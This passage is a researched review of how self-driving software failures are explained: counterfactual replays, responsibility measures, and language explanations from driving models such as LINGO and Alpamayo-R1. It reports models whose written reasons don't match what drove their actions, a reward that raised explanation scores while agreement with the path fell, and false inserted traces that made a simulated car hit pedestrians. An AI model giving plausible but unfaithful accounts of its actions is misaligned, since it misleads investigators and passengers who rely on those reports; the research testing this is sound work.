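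Yaacov and colleagues tested the guided search on 12 track designs in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more realistic driving simulator, with 100 crashes on each design and 15 to 19 obstacles per crash. They compared it with an exhaustive search that tries the smallest sets first and stops at the first that works. The guided search needed fewer runs in every group of crashes, saving 22 to 78 per cent in LiteRacer and 5 to 28 per cent in MetaDrive, where some groups still needed more than 1,000 runs per crash. The smaller savings in the more realistic simulator suggest that it may save less on real roads, where each run would also take longer.

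A second experiment used the explanations to find counterfactuals, which here are scenes as close as possible to the original but without that crash. Yaacov and colleagues compared the program with random changes and with DeCaF, which learns from earlier runs to predict which changes will work. Each method had 400 runs. The program spent a third of its runs looking for necessary explanations and the rest moving only the obstacles in those explanations.

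In LiteRacer, random changes and the new method both prevented the crash every time. The explanations reduced how much the scene had to change. On one narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 with the new method, 0.67 with DeCaF and 1.03 with random changes. In MetaDrive, the new method also succeeded more often than the other two.

### From the surroundings to the software

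To repair a car, an engineer needs to know what in its software caused the failure. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that looks for this cause by changing first the car's surroundings and then the software's settings. The program works on modular driving software, and the paper illustrates it with LAV, a research system that stopped without good reason in a simulated roundabout.

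In LAV, a neural network uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake for a red light or a hazard. LAV brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to around 0.2.

ROCAS first rebuilds the event in a simulator from the recorded positions of the car and everything near it. It then keeps the software the same and searches for the smallest change to the surroundings that prevents the failure. In the roundabout case, removing the truck was enough.

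ROCAS then compares the messages that the modules sent in the run with the failure and the run without it, looking for the first module on the way to the braking command whose output diverged. Two runs with the same set-up can still differ slightly, so ROCAS treats the differences in the first few seconds as noise and looks for a sudden increase.

Finally, ROCAS restores the original surroundings and searches that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the failure. The car must still drive much as it did before, because settings that kept it from moving would also prevent crashes. Raising the braking threshold to 0.5 got the car through the roundabout, but raising its maximum speed made no difference.

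Feng and colleagues ran ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types, involving two driving systems, LAV and Baidu's Apollo. ROCAS found a responsible setting for ten types. The other two types resulted from missing features. In one, Apollo had no way to avoid vehicles that approached from the side or behind while it was stationary. In the other, LAV left the road because no feasible route led to its destination.

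Apollo has 1,114 settings, and a search through all the modules found nothing in 12 hours. Narrowing the search to one module reduces it by an average of 85.8 per cent, according to Feng and colleagues. This appears to be a simple average over Apollo's four main modules, including control, which has very few settings and caused none of the accident types. For the other three, the reduction is between 80 and 85 per cent.

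Feng and colleagues call the setting that ROCAS finds a "misconfiguration", but that word is sometimes too strong. The threshold in the roundabout was low, but the network had also mistaken a truck for a traffic light. ROCAS can change the threshold but not the network's learned numbers, so it reports the threshold. In another case, LAV stopped for a traffic light meant for a different road, and ROCAS raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, a setting that might make a car drive through real red lights.

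Feng and colleagues checked whether the new settings created new dangers by testing them on 200 slightly altered versions of the original accidents. The vehicle completed more of these drives with the new settings than with the old ones. But the altered accidents probably include few situations in which the old settings were right. Feng and colleagues also say that a person still has to examine how the software uses a setting to understand the accident.

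All the accidents were simulated because companies rarely release data from real ones. ROCAS also cannot locate a faulty module or setting in software that consists of one trained network, only the object that triggered the failure. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which deals with heavy vehicles, works from the recording of the incident instead of replaying it. This removes the problem of fidelity, but an analyst cannot check a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning the event.

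### Explaining a choice by simulating other drivers

ROCAS is for engineers investigating an accident, but passengers are more likely to ask about an ordinary manoeuvre. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes CEMA, a program that answers such questions by simulating many ways the traffic could have developed.

Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA starts from a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 possible continuations. For each one, it randomly samples the other vehicles' destinations and paths, using the probabilities assigned by the car's prediction software. The car's planner responds to those vehicles, and CEMA records whether the car changes lanes.

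CEMA then produces two kinds of reason. It identifies the car's aim by subtracting the average travel time, collisions and comfort in the runs without the lane change from those in the runs with it. It identifies causes in the traffic by using logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to measure how strongly each feature of the other vehicles' behaviour is associated with the lane change. In this example, CEMA's explanation is that changing lanes shortens the journey, and that the vehicle ahead is slower because it is braking to turn right.

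This method can handle redundant causes, because some of the 100 runs will contain only one of them. But its result is an average over possible situations, so a feature that usually leads to a lane change could rank highly even if it mattered little in the event being explained. ROCAS instead searches for a specific change that would have altered one event.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated scenarios and found that its reasons agreed with explanations written by experts. The experts had designed the planner, and two of them, Gyevnar and Stefano Albrecht, also co-wrote the CEMA paper, so they knew how the planner worked but were not independent. CEMA still identified the main causes when the researchers added traffic, up to 20 vehicles in one scenario. Its rankings changed little when they made the predictions of other drivers much less accurate or ran fewer simulations.

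Two hundred people then rated explanations from 1 to 5. CEMA's explanations scored about as well as the best ones written by other people. These ratings show that CEMA's explanations are plausible. The evidence that they are faithful comes from the simulations, in which CEMA reruns the planner that made the decision.

CEMA also takes little computing power. It runs a hundred simulations on an ordinary computer, far fewer than the guided search for obstacles usually needs. But the researchers had to enter the questions as code and choose the features in advance. In the tests, the car also had accurate information about every other vehicle. CEMA could therefore explain that a car stopped because it detected a person in its lane, but not that it had mistaken steam for a person.

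### From cause to fault

Even a faithful replay would not settle who should pay for the crash in which the car braked for steam and was hit from behind. The driver behind would not have hit the car if it had not stopped, or if she had kept a longer distance. Either change alone would have been enough, so the stop and her short following distance each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

These scores cannot be used as shares of the damages, because they need not add up to 1. In the 11–0 election, they add up to 11/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility, but a court also has to decide whether each party acted as it should have. People's judgements of cause also depend partly on what is normal, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined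 definition that accounts for this. By that definition, an unexplained stop on an empty road might seem more of a cause than following a little too closely.

Chockler and Halpern separate blame from responsibility by making blame depend on what a person knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each had a one in ten chance of firing the live bullets.

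Chockler and Halpern add that in law it may matter more what someone should have known. For the manufacturer, the question is whether its engineers should have foreseen that steam could look like a pedestrian. Test records and internal emails could help answer that, but a replay cannot. They also leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter for moral responsibility.

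A replay can also test only the factors built into the simulator. In a replay of the Tempe crash, an analyst could remove Uber's one-second pause or keep Herzberg's tracking history. But a driving simulator has no setting for Uber's poor safety culture or Arizona's weak oversight, which the NTSB also listed as contributing factors.

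## Can a vehicle that learned to drive put its reasons into words?

A replay can take hundreds of simulated drives, which is far too long for a passenger who wants to know why the car just stopped. Since 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to answer such questions in sentences. At first a separate network described what the driving network did, but more recent driving networks produce the sentences themselves.

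Networks learn to write explanations from examples of reasons that people, or other language models, gave for somebody's driving. Nobody can supply a driving network's own reasons as examples, because nobody knows what they are. A network can therefore become very good at giving the reason a person would have had for braking in the same situation, whether or not the network braked for that reason.

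### A caption writer for a driving network

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, started from dashcam videos of people driving. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers who knew US road rules and asked them to imagine being driving instructors. Whenever the car's behaviour changed, a worker marked the start and end of the action, then wrote what the driver did in one box and why in another. For example, the driver moved into the left lane because a school bus ahead was stopping. The resulting dataset, BDD-X, contains 6,984 videos, with 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 actions.

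The workers never spoke to the drivers, so they had to infer the reasons from the video. They partly agreed with each other. In 165 clips, two workers described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 201 on a measure of shared wording. Reasons taken from a different video with the same action scored 137. The reasons therefore depended on the scene, but much of their wording followed from the action alone. For example, someone who knows only that a car stopped can write "because the light is red" and often be right.

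Kim and colleagues then trained a controller, a network that predicts the driver's acceleration and change of course from the video. It divides each image into 240 regions, describes each region i by a list of numbers xᵢ, and gives it a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1. The next stage of the network receives only the weighted sum

y = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₄₀x₂₄₀

so a region with a weight close to zero hardly affects the predicted commands. Displayed over the image, the weights form an attention map.

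A second network wrote the sentences. It received the controller's predicted commands, and Kim and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the image regions it used. With shared attention, it used the controller's own weighted sums. With matched attention, it calculated its own weights αʲ, and training penalised it for departing from the controller's weights αᶜ by adding up, over all regions,

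αᶜ (log αᶜ − log αʲ)

With independent attention, the explanation generator calculated its own attention weights and was not penalized for differing from the controller's. Kim and colleagues call the resulting sentences rationalizations, because they justify the behaviour from outside, and call the others introspective explanations, because those draw on the controller's internal state.

Three judges rated the output for 250 clips. A sentence counted as correct if at least two of them accepted it:

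| Attention | Reasons judged correct | Descriptions of the action judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 66.0% | 93.5% |
| Independent | 64.0% | 92.8% |
| Shared | 62.4% | 90.8% |

Describing the action was much easier than giving the reason. The differences between the versions are small, since two percentage points is five clips. The version with the closest link to the controller scored lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller also gives weight to places where something important, such as a stop sign, could appear, and that this interferes with the text generator. Both introspective versions beat the independent one on automatic measures of overlap with the workers' wording.

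Neither test measures whether the sentences are faithful to the controller, because the judges could compare them only with the video. In one clip, the controller's attention was on a vehicle ahead. The introspective versions' explanations cited the slow car in front, while the independent version's explanation was that the car was turning right. A person watching the road might have accepted either.

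Attention is also an imperfect guide to causes because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a region can have a high weight without affecting the output. They cite earlier work that filtered out such regions, removing about 60 per cent of the highlighted pixels, but left that step for later. They did train the controller to concentrate its attention on fewer regions, which makes the map easier to read, but at the strongest setting its average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 5.02 m/s².

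The sentences could not have influenced the driving, because Kim and colleagues trained the controller first and kept it fixed while they trained the text generator.

### From commentator to driver

Wayve, a self-driving company in London, had expert drivers in the UK explain their decisions aloud as they drove, saying for instance that they were slowing because a car was merging into their lane. According to Freethink's *Self-driving cars can now tell passengers what they're thinking*, the drivers followed set protocols to keep their commentary uniform. Wayve used the commentary to train LINGO-1, a model it launched in September 2023 that comments on driving scenes and answers questions about them.

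A driver knows her own reasons better than a stranger watching the video does, so this data avoided one weakness of BDD-X. But LINGO-1 did not drive the car. Wayve's launch press release, *Robot car talk*, calls it an "open-loop driving commentator", which means that its output had no effect on the car. The Decoder listed integrating it into the driving loop as a remaining technical challenge. The model was trained only on data from London and other parts of the UK, and it sometimes gave wrong answers.

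LINGO-1 learned how an expert British driver would explain a scene. If the driving network had slowed for an odd shadow while a car was merging nearby, LINGO-1's explanation would probably have mentioned the car. Press coverage tended to blur the distinction between such an explanation and the actual cause of the network's action. Fortune (2023), for example, described a model that could take users through the reasoning behind its own driving actions.

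In April 2024, Wayve announced LINGO-2, which outputs both a path for the car to drive and a commentary. It combines a vision model with a language model that predicts the next word of a text. In the announcement, carried by Automotive World, Wayve describes LINGO-2 as the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads.

Because one network produces both outputs, a mistake about the scene is more likely to affect both the commentary and the path. That makes the commentary better evidence of the vehicle's reasons than LINGO-1's. But the network could still learn to base its driving on some features of the image and its commentary on others, as long as both outputs resembled the training examples.

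Researchers have used training to try to connect a model's words more closely to its actions. *SimLingo* (2025) introduced a task called Action Dreaming, in which the model has to match its actions to the instructions it receives. This teaches the model to connect "slow down" with slowing down. It does not show that the model's own explanations are true, because a model can follow instructions without being able to explain its decisions accurately.

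### Labelling causes without hindsight

Some newer models write a reasoning trace before they produce a path. Nvidia described one in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model takes in camera images and the car's recent movement, writes a sentence or two about what the car should do and why, and then outputs a path for roughly the next six seconds.

Nvidia identified three faults in the explanations in earlier datasets. Some advised caution without naming a specific action. Others listed facts irrelevant to the decision, such as sunny weather. A third group cited events that happened after the decision, because whoever wrote them could see the whole clip. Training on this third group teaches a model to name causes that its cameras could not yet have recorded.

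To avoid these faults, Nvidia designed a labelling procedure it calls Chain of Causation. Annotators work on eight-second clips in which the car begins to change its behaviour about half a second after the two-second mark:

1. Using only the first two seconds, the annotator marks everything that might influence the driving, such as a red light or a pedestrian near a crossing.
2. The annotator then watches the rest, discards the clip if the driving is illegal or unsafe, and picks what the driver did from a list of 15 decisions. There can be at most one decision about speed and one about steering.
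3. Finally, the annotator writes a short text linking the decision to causes marked in the first step, adding the route or traffic rules where they matter.

A second annotator checks each label, and auditors check 10 to 20 per cent of them again. But language models such as GPT-5 labelled most of the dataset's 700,000 clips, and Nvidia estimates that about a tenth need human checking. The models also received the later part of each clip, with an instruction to take the causes from the first two seconds. That is a weaker safeguard than the human annotators' software, which kept the two parts separate.

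The procedure also needs a rule for choosing which of several causes to name. When an automated car stops behind another at a red light, Nvidia's rule is to name the car ahead, because it is the more immediate cause. Under the but-for test, the cause would be the light, because traffic would be moving without it, whereas removing the car ahead would still leave the automated car stopping for the light. Nvidia's rule is reasonable for explaining the stop to a passenger, but a model trained on these labels will follow it regardless of what the model's own path depended on.

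Nvidia had GPT-5 grade a sample of 2,000 labels using true-or-false questions, and GPT-5's answers matched those of human graders 92 per cent of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8 per cent higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the free-form labels did not have to name a decision or a cause.

Even a perfect label would describe why a sensible person would have acted as the driver did. As with BDD-X, nobody asked the driver.

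### Rewarding words that match the path

After training on these labels, the model still often produced a written trace that didn't match its path. In one scene, the trace had the car stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in the path the car stopped halfway and never started again. Nvidia scored the agreement between text and path at 0.62 out of 1.

Nvidia then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same scene, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It combined three rewards:

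- **Reasoning.** A language model compares the trace with the label and gives it 0 to 5 points.
- **Agreement.** A program converts the path into simple movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and works out from the trace what the car is supposed to do. The score is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either does not match or the program cannot interpret the trace.
- **Safety and comfort.** The path scores better if it stays close to the human driver's, avoids collisions and has no jerky movements.

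Nvidia tested the rewards on a small version of the model:

| Training | Reasoning score | Agreement | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reasoning and agreement rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus all three | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When Nvidia rewarded only the reasoning, the language model grading the traces scored them much higher, but the traces agreed less with the path. Anyone judging the model by its explanations would have thought it had become more trustworthy. Nvidia describes the result as fluent explanations with no causal connection to the action. Adding the agreement reward fixed much of this and brought the paths closer to those of human drivers. With all three rewards, about one trace in six still failed the agreement check.

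That check compares the action in the trace with the car's movement and ignores the stated cause. A trace that gives a pedestrian as the reason for braking scores the same as one that gives a red light. Only the reasoning reward deals with causes, and it compares them with a label about a human driver. So none of the rewards depends on whether the stated cause is what actually influenced the model's path.

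The system also produces its path differently in training and on the road. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes the path itself, as a series of coded accelerations and curves. In the car, a separate decoder produces the path because it is faster and its paths are smoother. The decoder has access to the trace, but Nvidia's agreement reward was not designed to adjust it.

### Does writing reasons improve the driving?

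Nvidia reports that explanations also made its model drive better. On difficult scenes, the closest of the model's six predicted paths was an average of 0.868 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.994 metres for a version that wrote no explanations. Counting only the closest path can understate the error, because a car has to choose one path without knowing which is best.

Nvidia also trained a version that named simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate", without giving reasons. Its error was 0.928 metres, so about half the improvement on difficult scenes came from naming the action. Giving reasons accounted for at most the rest.

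The results in simulation are mixed. Over 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, the car left the road in 17 per cent of scenes without reasoning and 11 per cent with it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent. Nvidia presents this as a 25 per cent reduction, but it may be chance, because the margins of error were two to three percentage points. When only close encounters that were the car's fault are counted, the two versions were practically equal, with 0.87 km between incidents with reasoning and 0.86 km without. Other road users in the simulator followed their recorded paths and could not react, a limitation that also affects crash replays.

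Nvidia also tested the model in a vehicle on city streets and reports that nobody had to intervene. It describes one intersection but gives no mileage, so the tests show that the model can run in a car but little about how safely it drives.

The sentences take time to write. Yu and colleagues regard it as an unresolved problem that reasoning in language is slow while vehicle control requires responses within milliseconds. On a powerful graphics processor, Nvidia's model takes 99 milliseconds to get from image to path, and it spends 70 of those writing a trace of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). The version that writes no trace takes 29 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about a metre in the extra 70 milliseconds.

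A trace this short has room for an action and one or two causes. Nvidia suggests that later models could save time by writing traces only in dangerous or ambiguous situations. An investigator might then find no trace for the most puzzling failures, in which the software treated a dangerous scene as ordinary.

### What drivers count as a reason

The labels behind these models reflect someone's judgement of what makes a good reason. *NARRATE* can be used to check that judgement against the reasons drivers give. Researchers from Queensland University of Technology rode with 35 experienced drivers, five of them driving instructors, around a 14.5 km route in Brisbane. A researcher in the front seat asked about manoeuvres once they were over and it was safe to talk, while an engineer in the back marked events to discuss later.

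After the drive, participants watched 15-second clips of those events. The researchers asked them what they had done, why, what they had perceived and what else could have happened. They also asked why a driver had not done something, such as changing lanes. Such omissions make up 9 per cent of the 2,050 events, and a monitor or log that records only actions would miss them.

Explanations given on the road had a median length of 13 words, and those given afterwards had 19. The researchers divided their content into three levels that psychologists use to describe awareness of a situation. Their example is a driver who slows for a traffic light:

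| Level | Example | Explanations while driving | Explanations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The light ahead was turning amber | 89.0% | 83.3% |
| Comprehension | So the driver needed to slow down | 93.6% | 91.3% |
| Projection | A car close behind might not stop in time | 69.1% | 70.2% |

About 59 per cent of explanations contained all three levels, so most of the drivers' explanations included what might have happened next as well as what was there. In the example, "because the light was amber" would be true but would leave out the car behind, which may be why the driver braked early and gently.

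These figures depend partly on who did the labelling. On a shared sample, one annotator found projection in 72 per cent of explanations, another in 60 per cent and a third in only 13 per cent. The released labels mostly follow the annotator with the highest figure. If trained annotators disagree this much about whether a sentence refers to what may happen next, a program that scores explanations for projection will reflect the judgement of some annotators and not others.

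The example also shows a problem with borrowing human reasons. The model in Nvidia's experiments used two forward-facing cameras. A model with those cameras cannot detect a car close behind, yet it could learn from drivers like this one to mention such a car whenever it brakes for an amber light. There often would be a car behind, but it could not have influenced the model's path.

Drivers can also be mistaken about why they did something, particularly when they watch a clip of it later and can see how it ended. The dataset is small and covers one daytime route in a country that drives on the left. A model trained on it might give reasons that suit only Brisbane's road rules. LINGO-1 had a similar limitation because its training was limited to Britain.

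*NARRATE* trained language models to write the drivers' explanations from a description of the action, the type of situation and the car's speed and acceleration. The best model scored 0.036 out of 1 for matching the drivers' phrases. Low scores are partly unavoidable, because people can explain the same manoeuvre in many different words. On a measure designed to compare meaning instead of wording, the best model scored 0.895, but explanations picked at random from other events scored 0.872. Scores of this kind therefore barely distinguish relevant reasons from irrelevant ones.

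### One scene from camera to sentence

Suppose the car that braked for steam had been running a model built like Nvidia's. Its cameras record a white plume above the road. The model cuts each image into patches and turns them into 160 lists of numbers. No list labels an object, but if the plume is roughly the height and shape of a person, some of the numbers may resemble those a pedestrian would produce.

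The model next writes its trace one token at a time, with each token depending on the images, the car's recent movement and the words already written. The trace might read "Stopping to yield to the pedestrian in the lane." The model may write "pedestrian" because of the plume, but it may also do so because pedestrians are among the most common things to follow "yield to" in the training data, so the stated reason could already differ from the actual cause at this point.

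The model was also not trained to describe its own mistakes. Its labels come from drives that annotators considered safe and legal, so few, if any, would show a driver stopping for steam that looked like a person. If the vehicle stops by mistake, the trace will probably contain a reason that would make a careful driver stop, whatever actually misled the network.

The decoder then produces the path. It starts with random accelerations and curves and refines them in a few steps. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the design, the decoder draws at every layer on the language model's stored values for the images, the car's movement and the instructions, as well as for the trace. The plume can therefore affect the path through the word "pedestrian", or directly through the images, or both. The same sentence could appear in the log in at least three different cases:

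- The decoder relied on the word. The trace is then faithful, although there was no pedestrian.
- The decoder reacted to the plume in the images and would have stopped whatever the trace contained. The trace still points to the right object, but writing it made no difference.
- The decoder reacted to something else, such as a dark patch on the road, and the plume affected only the words. The trace is then plausible and wrong.

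The agreement check would pass the trace in each case, because the text describes a stop and the car stops.

The car's control software then follows the path. If a separate emergency braking system intervenes, as Volvo's would have done in Tempe if Uber had left it on, the trace contains nothing about it. The model also generates a new trace each time it plans. At 99 milliseconds per plan, a three-second stop could produce about 30 traces, and someone would have to decide which of them the passenger hears. The traces might alternate between a pedestrian, a cyclist and an obstacle, as Uber's labels did.

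The vehicle's explanations would still be useful to an investigator. If the log contained the word "pedestrian" and the video showed a plume of steam, she could suspect within minutes that the vehicle had mistaken the steam for a person. To find out whether the braking depended on that word, she would have to change it and run the decoder again.

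## How can anyone tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones?

Since 2025, several research groups have edited the words or the camera images of driving models to see whether the driving changed. In most of the models, the words influenced the driving less than a passenger would assume.

### Testing the car that stopped for steam

Suppose the images show a dark patch on the road as well as the plume of steam, but the trace cites only a pedestrian. An engineer who has the model and the stored images could test the stated reason by erasing the plume and having the model write a new trace and plan a new path. She could erase the dark patch instead to test whether it affected the plan even though the trace doesn't mention it. She could also test whether the trace's words affect the plan by leaving the images alone, replacing the trace with "The road is clear, so keep going", and having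 the decoder plan from that.

The results would differ according to what had caused the stop:

| Cause of the stop | Plume erased | Dark patch erased | Trace replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plume, through the word "pedestrian" | Drives on | Stops | Drives on |
| The plume, directly through the images | Drives on | Stops | Stops |
| The dark patch | Stops | Drives on, though the trace still cites a pedestrian | Stops |

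If removing the plume makes the car drive on, the stop depended on the plume, and the trace identified the right object but misnamed it. If removing the dark patch makes the car drive on while the trace still cites a pedestrian, the trace left out the cause. To learn whether the words in the trace affected the car's path, testers have to replace the trace itself.

Even if the car still stops with the new trace, the old one may have had an effect. The word and the plume may each have been enough to make the car stop, like the late label and the pause in the example of the stopped van. The engineer can check by erasing the plume and forcing the model to keep its original sentence. If the car then stops on an empty road, the words alone can make it stop.

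She also needs controls, because an edit can affect a network for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Erasing the plume badly may leave a smudge that the network reacts to, and unfamiliar wording may shift the path even if the meaning is the same. Researchers therefore compare each edit with a harmless one, such as a paraphrase.

### Heat maps that ignore the network

Engineers often explain a vision network with a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced the output most. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple check on these maps. They erased everything a trained network had learned by replacing its parameters with random numbers, then drew the maps again. A map that shows what the network relies on should change completely, but with some methods it barely changed. Those methods behaved much like edge detectors, so they drew a convincing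 outline of an object whether or not the network could recognise it.

Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, passed Adebayo's check, but passing shows only that a map depends on the network in some way. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, report that in driving software Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that had played no part in the decision. They cite a survey for this rather than an experiment, and Adebayo's check exposes a different fault.

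Patapati and colleagues conclude that a driving model should produce its action and its reason in the same pass, which they expect to eliminate mismatches between the two. They did not test this on their own model. Other researchers found many mismatches in models that write their reasons before they plan.

### Good answers without any images

If a model would have given the same reason whatever the cameras recorded, that reason can't be faithful. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested for this with DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions and answers about driving scenes. They tested 12 vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. Each model was given clean images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or a failed camera, and completely black images.

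GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do next scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. Another language model graded these answers and might have scored fluent writing higher, so Xie and colleagues also counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions. When asked what a nearby object was doing, GPT-4o was right 59 per cent of the time with clean images and 59.5 per cent with none. People scored 93.3 per cent with clean images.

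Of the seven models with results reported for this comparison, four lost 2.5 percentage points or less without images, but the other three lost more than 20. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60 to 23.5 per cent, so it must have been using the images.

The questions helped the models guess because they included the camera's name and the object's position in the picture, and a car at the far left of a frame is more likely to be doing some things than others. The models also rarely reported without prompting that an image was unusable. When a question mentioned the damage, most models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not tell from the image.

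Researchers have since built harder tests. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists several, including one that uses 20 kinds of disturbance and scores both the reasoning and the decision.

DriveBench shows that a plausible answer about a road is poor evidence that the model based the answer on the road. But the models tested only answered questions, so DriveBench can't show whether a driving model's words affect its path.

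### Planning without the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, examined that link by training several versions of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, on about 50,000 recorded driving scenes. They withheld different information from each version, then scored its planned path over the next three seconds, with 100 as the best possible score:

| Images | Written reasoning | Speed, past path and route | Score |
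|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 92.6 |
| No | No | Yes | 92.9 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 54.6 |

Neither writing reasons nor using images changed the model's score. The model seems to have planned mostly by extending the car's recent movement along its route. The result also casts doubt on the scoring. A car with no images cannot notice a pedestrian, so if it scores as well as the others, few of the scenes can have depended on avoiding one.

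Song and colleagues also took the version that writes reasons and, before it planned, replaced the decision in its trace with an incompatible one from another scene. The average score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. This is strong evidence that the decision in the text rarely mattered, though the path could have changed a lot in a few scenes without much effect on the average.

Their most striking result came from mirroring the sideways movement in the car's past path, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned manoeuvre flipped too. In the traces of a version that had also been trained with reinforcement learning, the text still cited the images in support of the original direction, and it contradicted the path in every sample they tested.

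In a related test, the researchers added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. The end of the planned path moved by an average of 5.9 metres, about twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. It is sensible for a planner to rely somewhat on speed readings, because still images show motion poorly, but a careful planner should not exaggerate an error in them.

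### Rewriting the trace

The researchers had trained these models for the experiment. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that other teams had released: AutoVLA, ORION, Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the images the same and edited each model's own reasoning trace in three ways. They deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or had a language model rewrite the decision, for instance changing "nudge left" to "nudge right".

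They measured the average distance between the original path and the new one, and subtracted the change that a mere paraphrase caused. To give a sense of scale, they also blanked the cameras:

| Model | Text deleted | Filler | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
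| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected ORION and AutoVLA more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Changing the meaning did affect the two Alpamayo models. The ORION results come from 799 scenes in one dataset, and the others come from 349 recorded events in another.

Manalu and colleagues describe the link between words and driving as weak even in Alpamayo-1.5, because rewriting the decision in its trace moved its path only a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That comparison is rather harsh, since any model needs images to follow the road, whatever its trace contains, and changing a nudge from left to right may correctly move the path by only a metre or so.

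They also erased the object that each trace cited from the images. Five people checked samples of the edited images and rated the chosen erasing method 4.6 out of 5. The new traces consistently left out the erased object, which suggests that these models take the objects they cite from the images. But the path did not always change to match the new trace. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's trace changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed almost the same.

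### Why ORION's words match its driving

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber tested ORION and the two Alpamayo models in the CARLA simulator. They first measured how often the speed change described in the text matched the one the model planned. ORION did best, with a match 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the situation. When a stopped car blocked the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, Alpamayo-1.5's text matched its plan only 13 per cent of the time, partly because it had slowed early and its text still called for slowing when it was barely moving.

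Then, on an empty road, they replaced the text with a trace that ORION had once written while braking. At 82 per cent of the steps, ORION planned to cover less distance over the next three seconds. The average reduction over all steps was 0.44 metres. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost exactly the same effect, so the reduction does not show that ORION was responding to their meaning. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect, and a trace that called for acceleration made the car brake.

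ORION's text can affect its driving, but apparently not through what the text means. The text and the path agree because both depend on the same images. For example, a red light leads the model both to write about stopping and to stop.

Changing the text that Alpamayo-1.5 generated changed how it drove. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted a sentence about a pedestrian on an empty road, the car had travelled 14.9 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. A sentence about a car ahead reduced the distance by 20.1 metres. When they reinserted the model's own text as a control, the planned path did not change.

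They also tested whether a false trace could keep the car from stopping for a real hazard. When the trace falsely described the road as clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false trace had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car. Without the false trace, the car stopped every time. A trace that influences the driving is more useful as an explanation, but mistakes in it can also affect the braking.

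These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. Alpamayo was trained on real camera images, so CARLA's artificial ones may have weakened its vision and made it depend more on the text. Licensing restrictions kept Nguyen and colleagues from testing it on images like those in its training data.

### Does training for agreement help?

Developers can reply that training could fix these failures. In Nvidia's own experiments, rewarding agreement between a model's text and its driving path brought the two much closer together, and a model whose path matches its text should be easier to trust.

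Comparing the Alpamayo models gives this reply some support. The released Alpamayo-R1 learned only from labelled examples, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning intended to improve agreement. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, inserted text affected R1's planned path only a third to a fifth as much as Alpamayo-1.5's. Manalu and colleagues found a similar difference when they inserted a decision from another scene, which moved R1's path by 0.07 metres and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.48 metres. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 also had a stronger language model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

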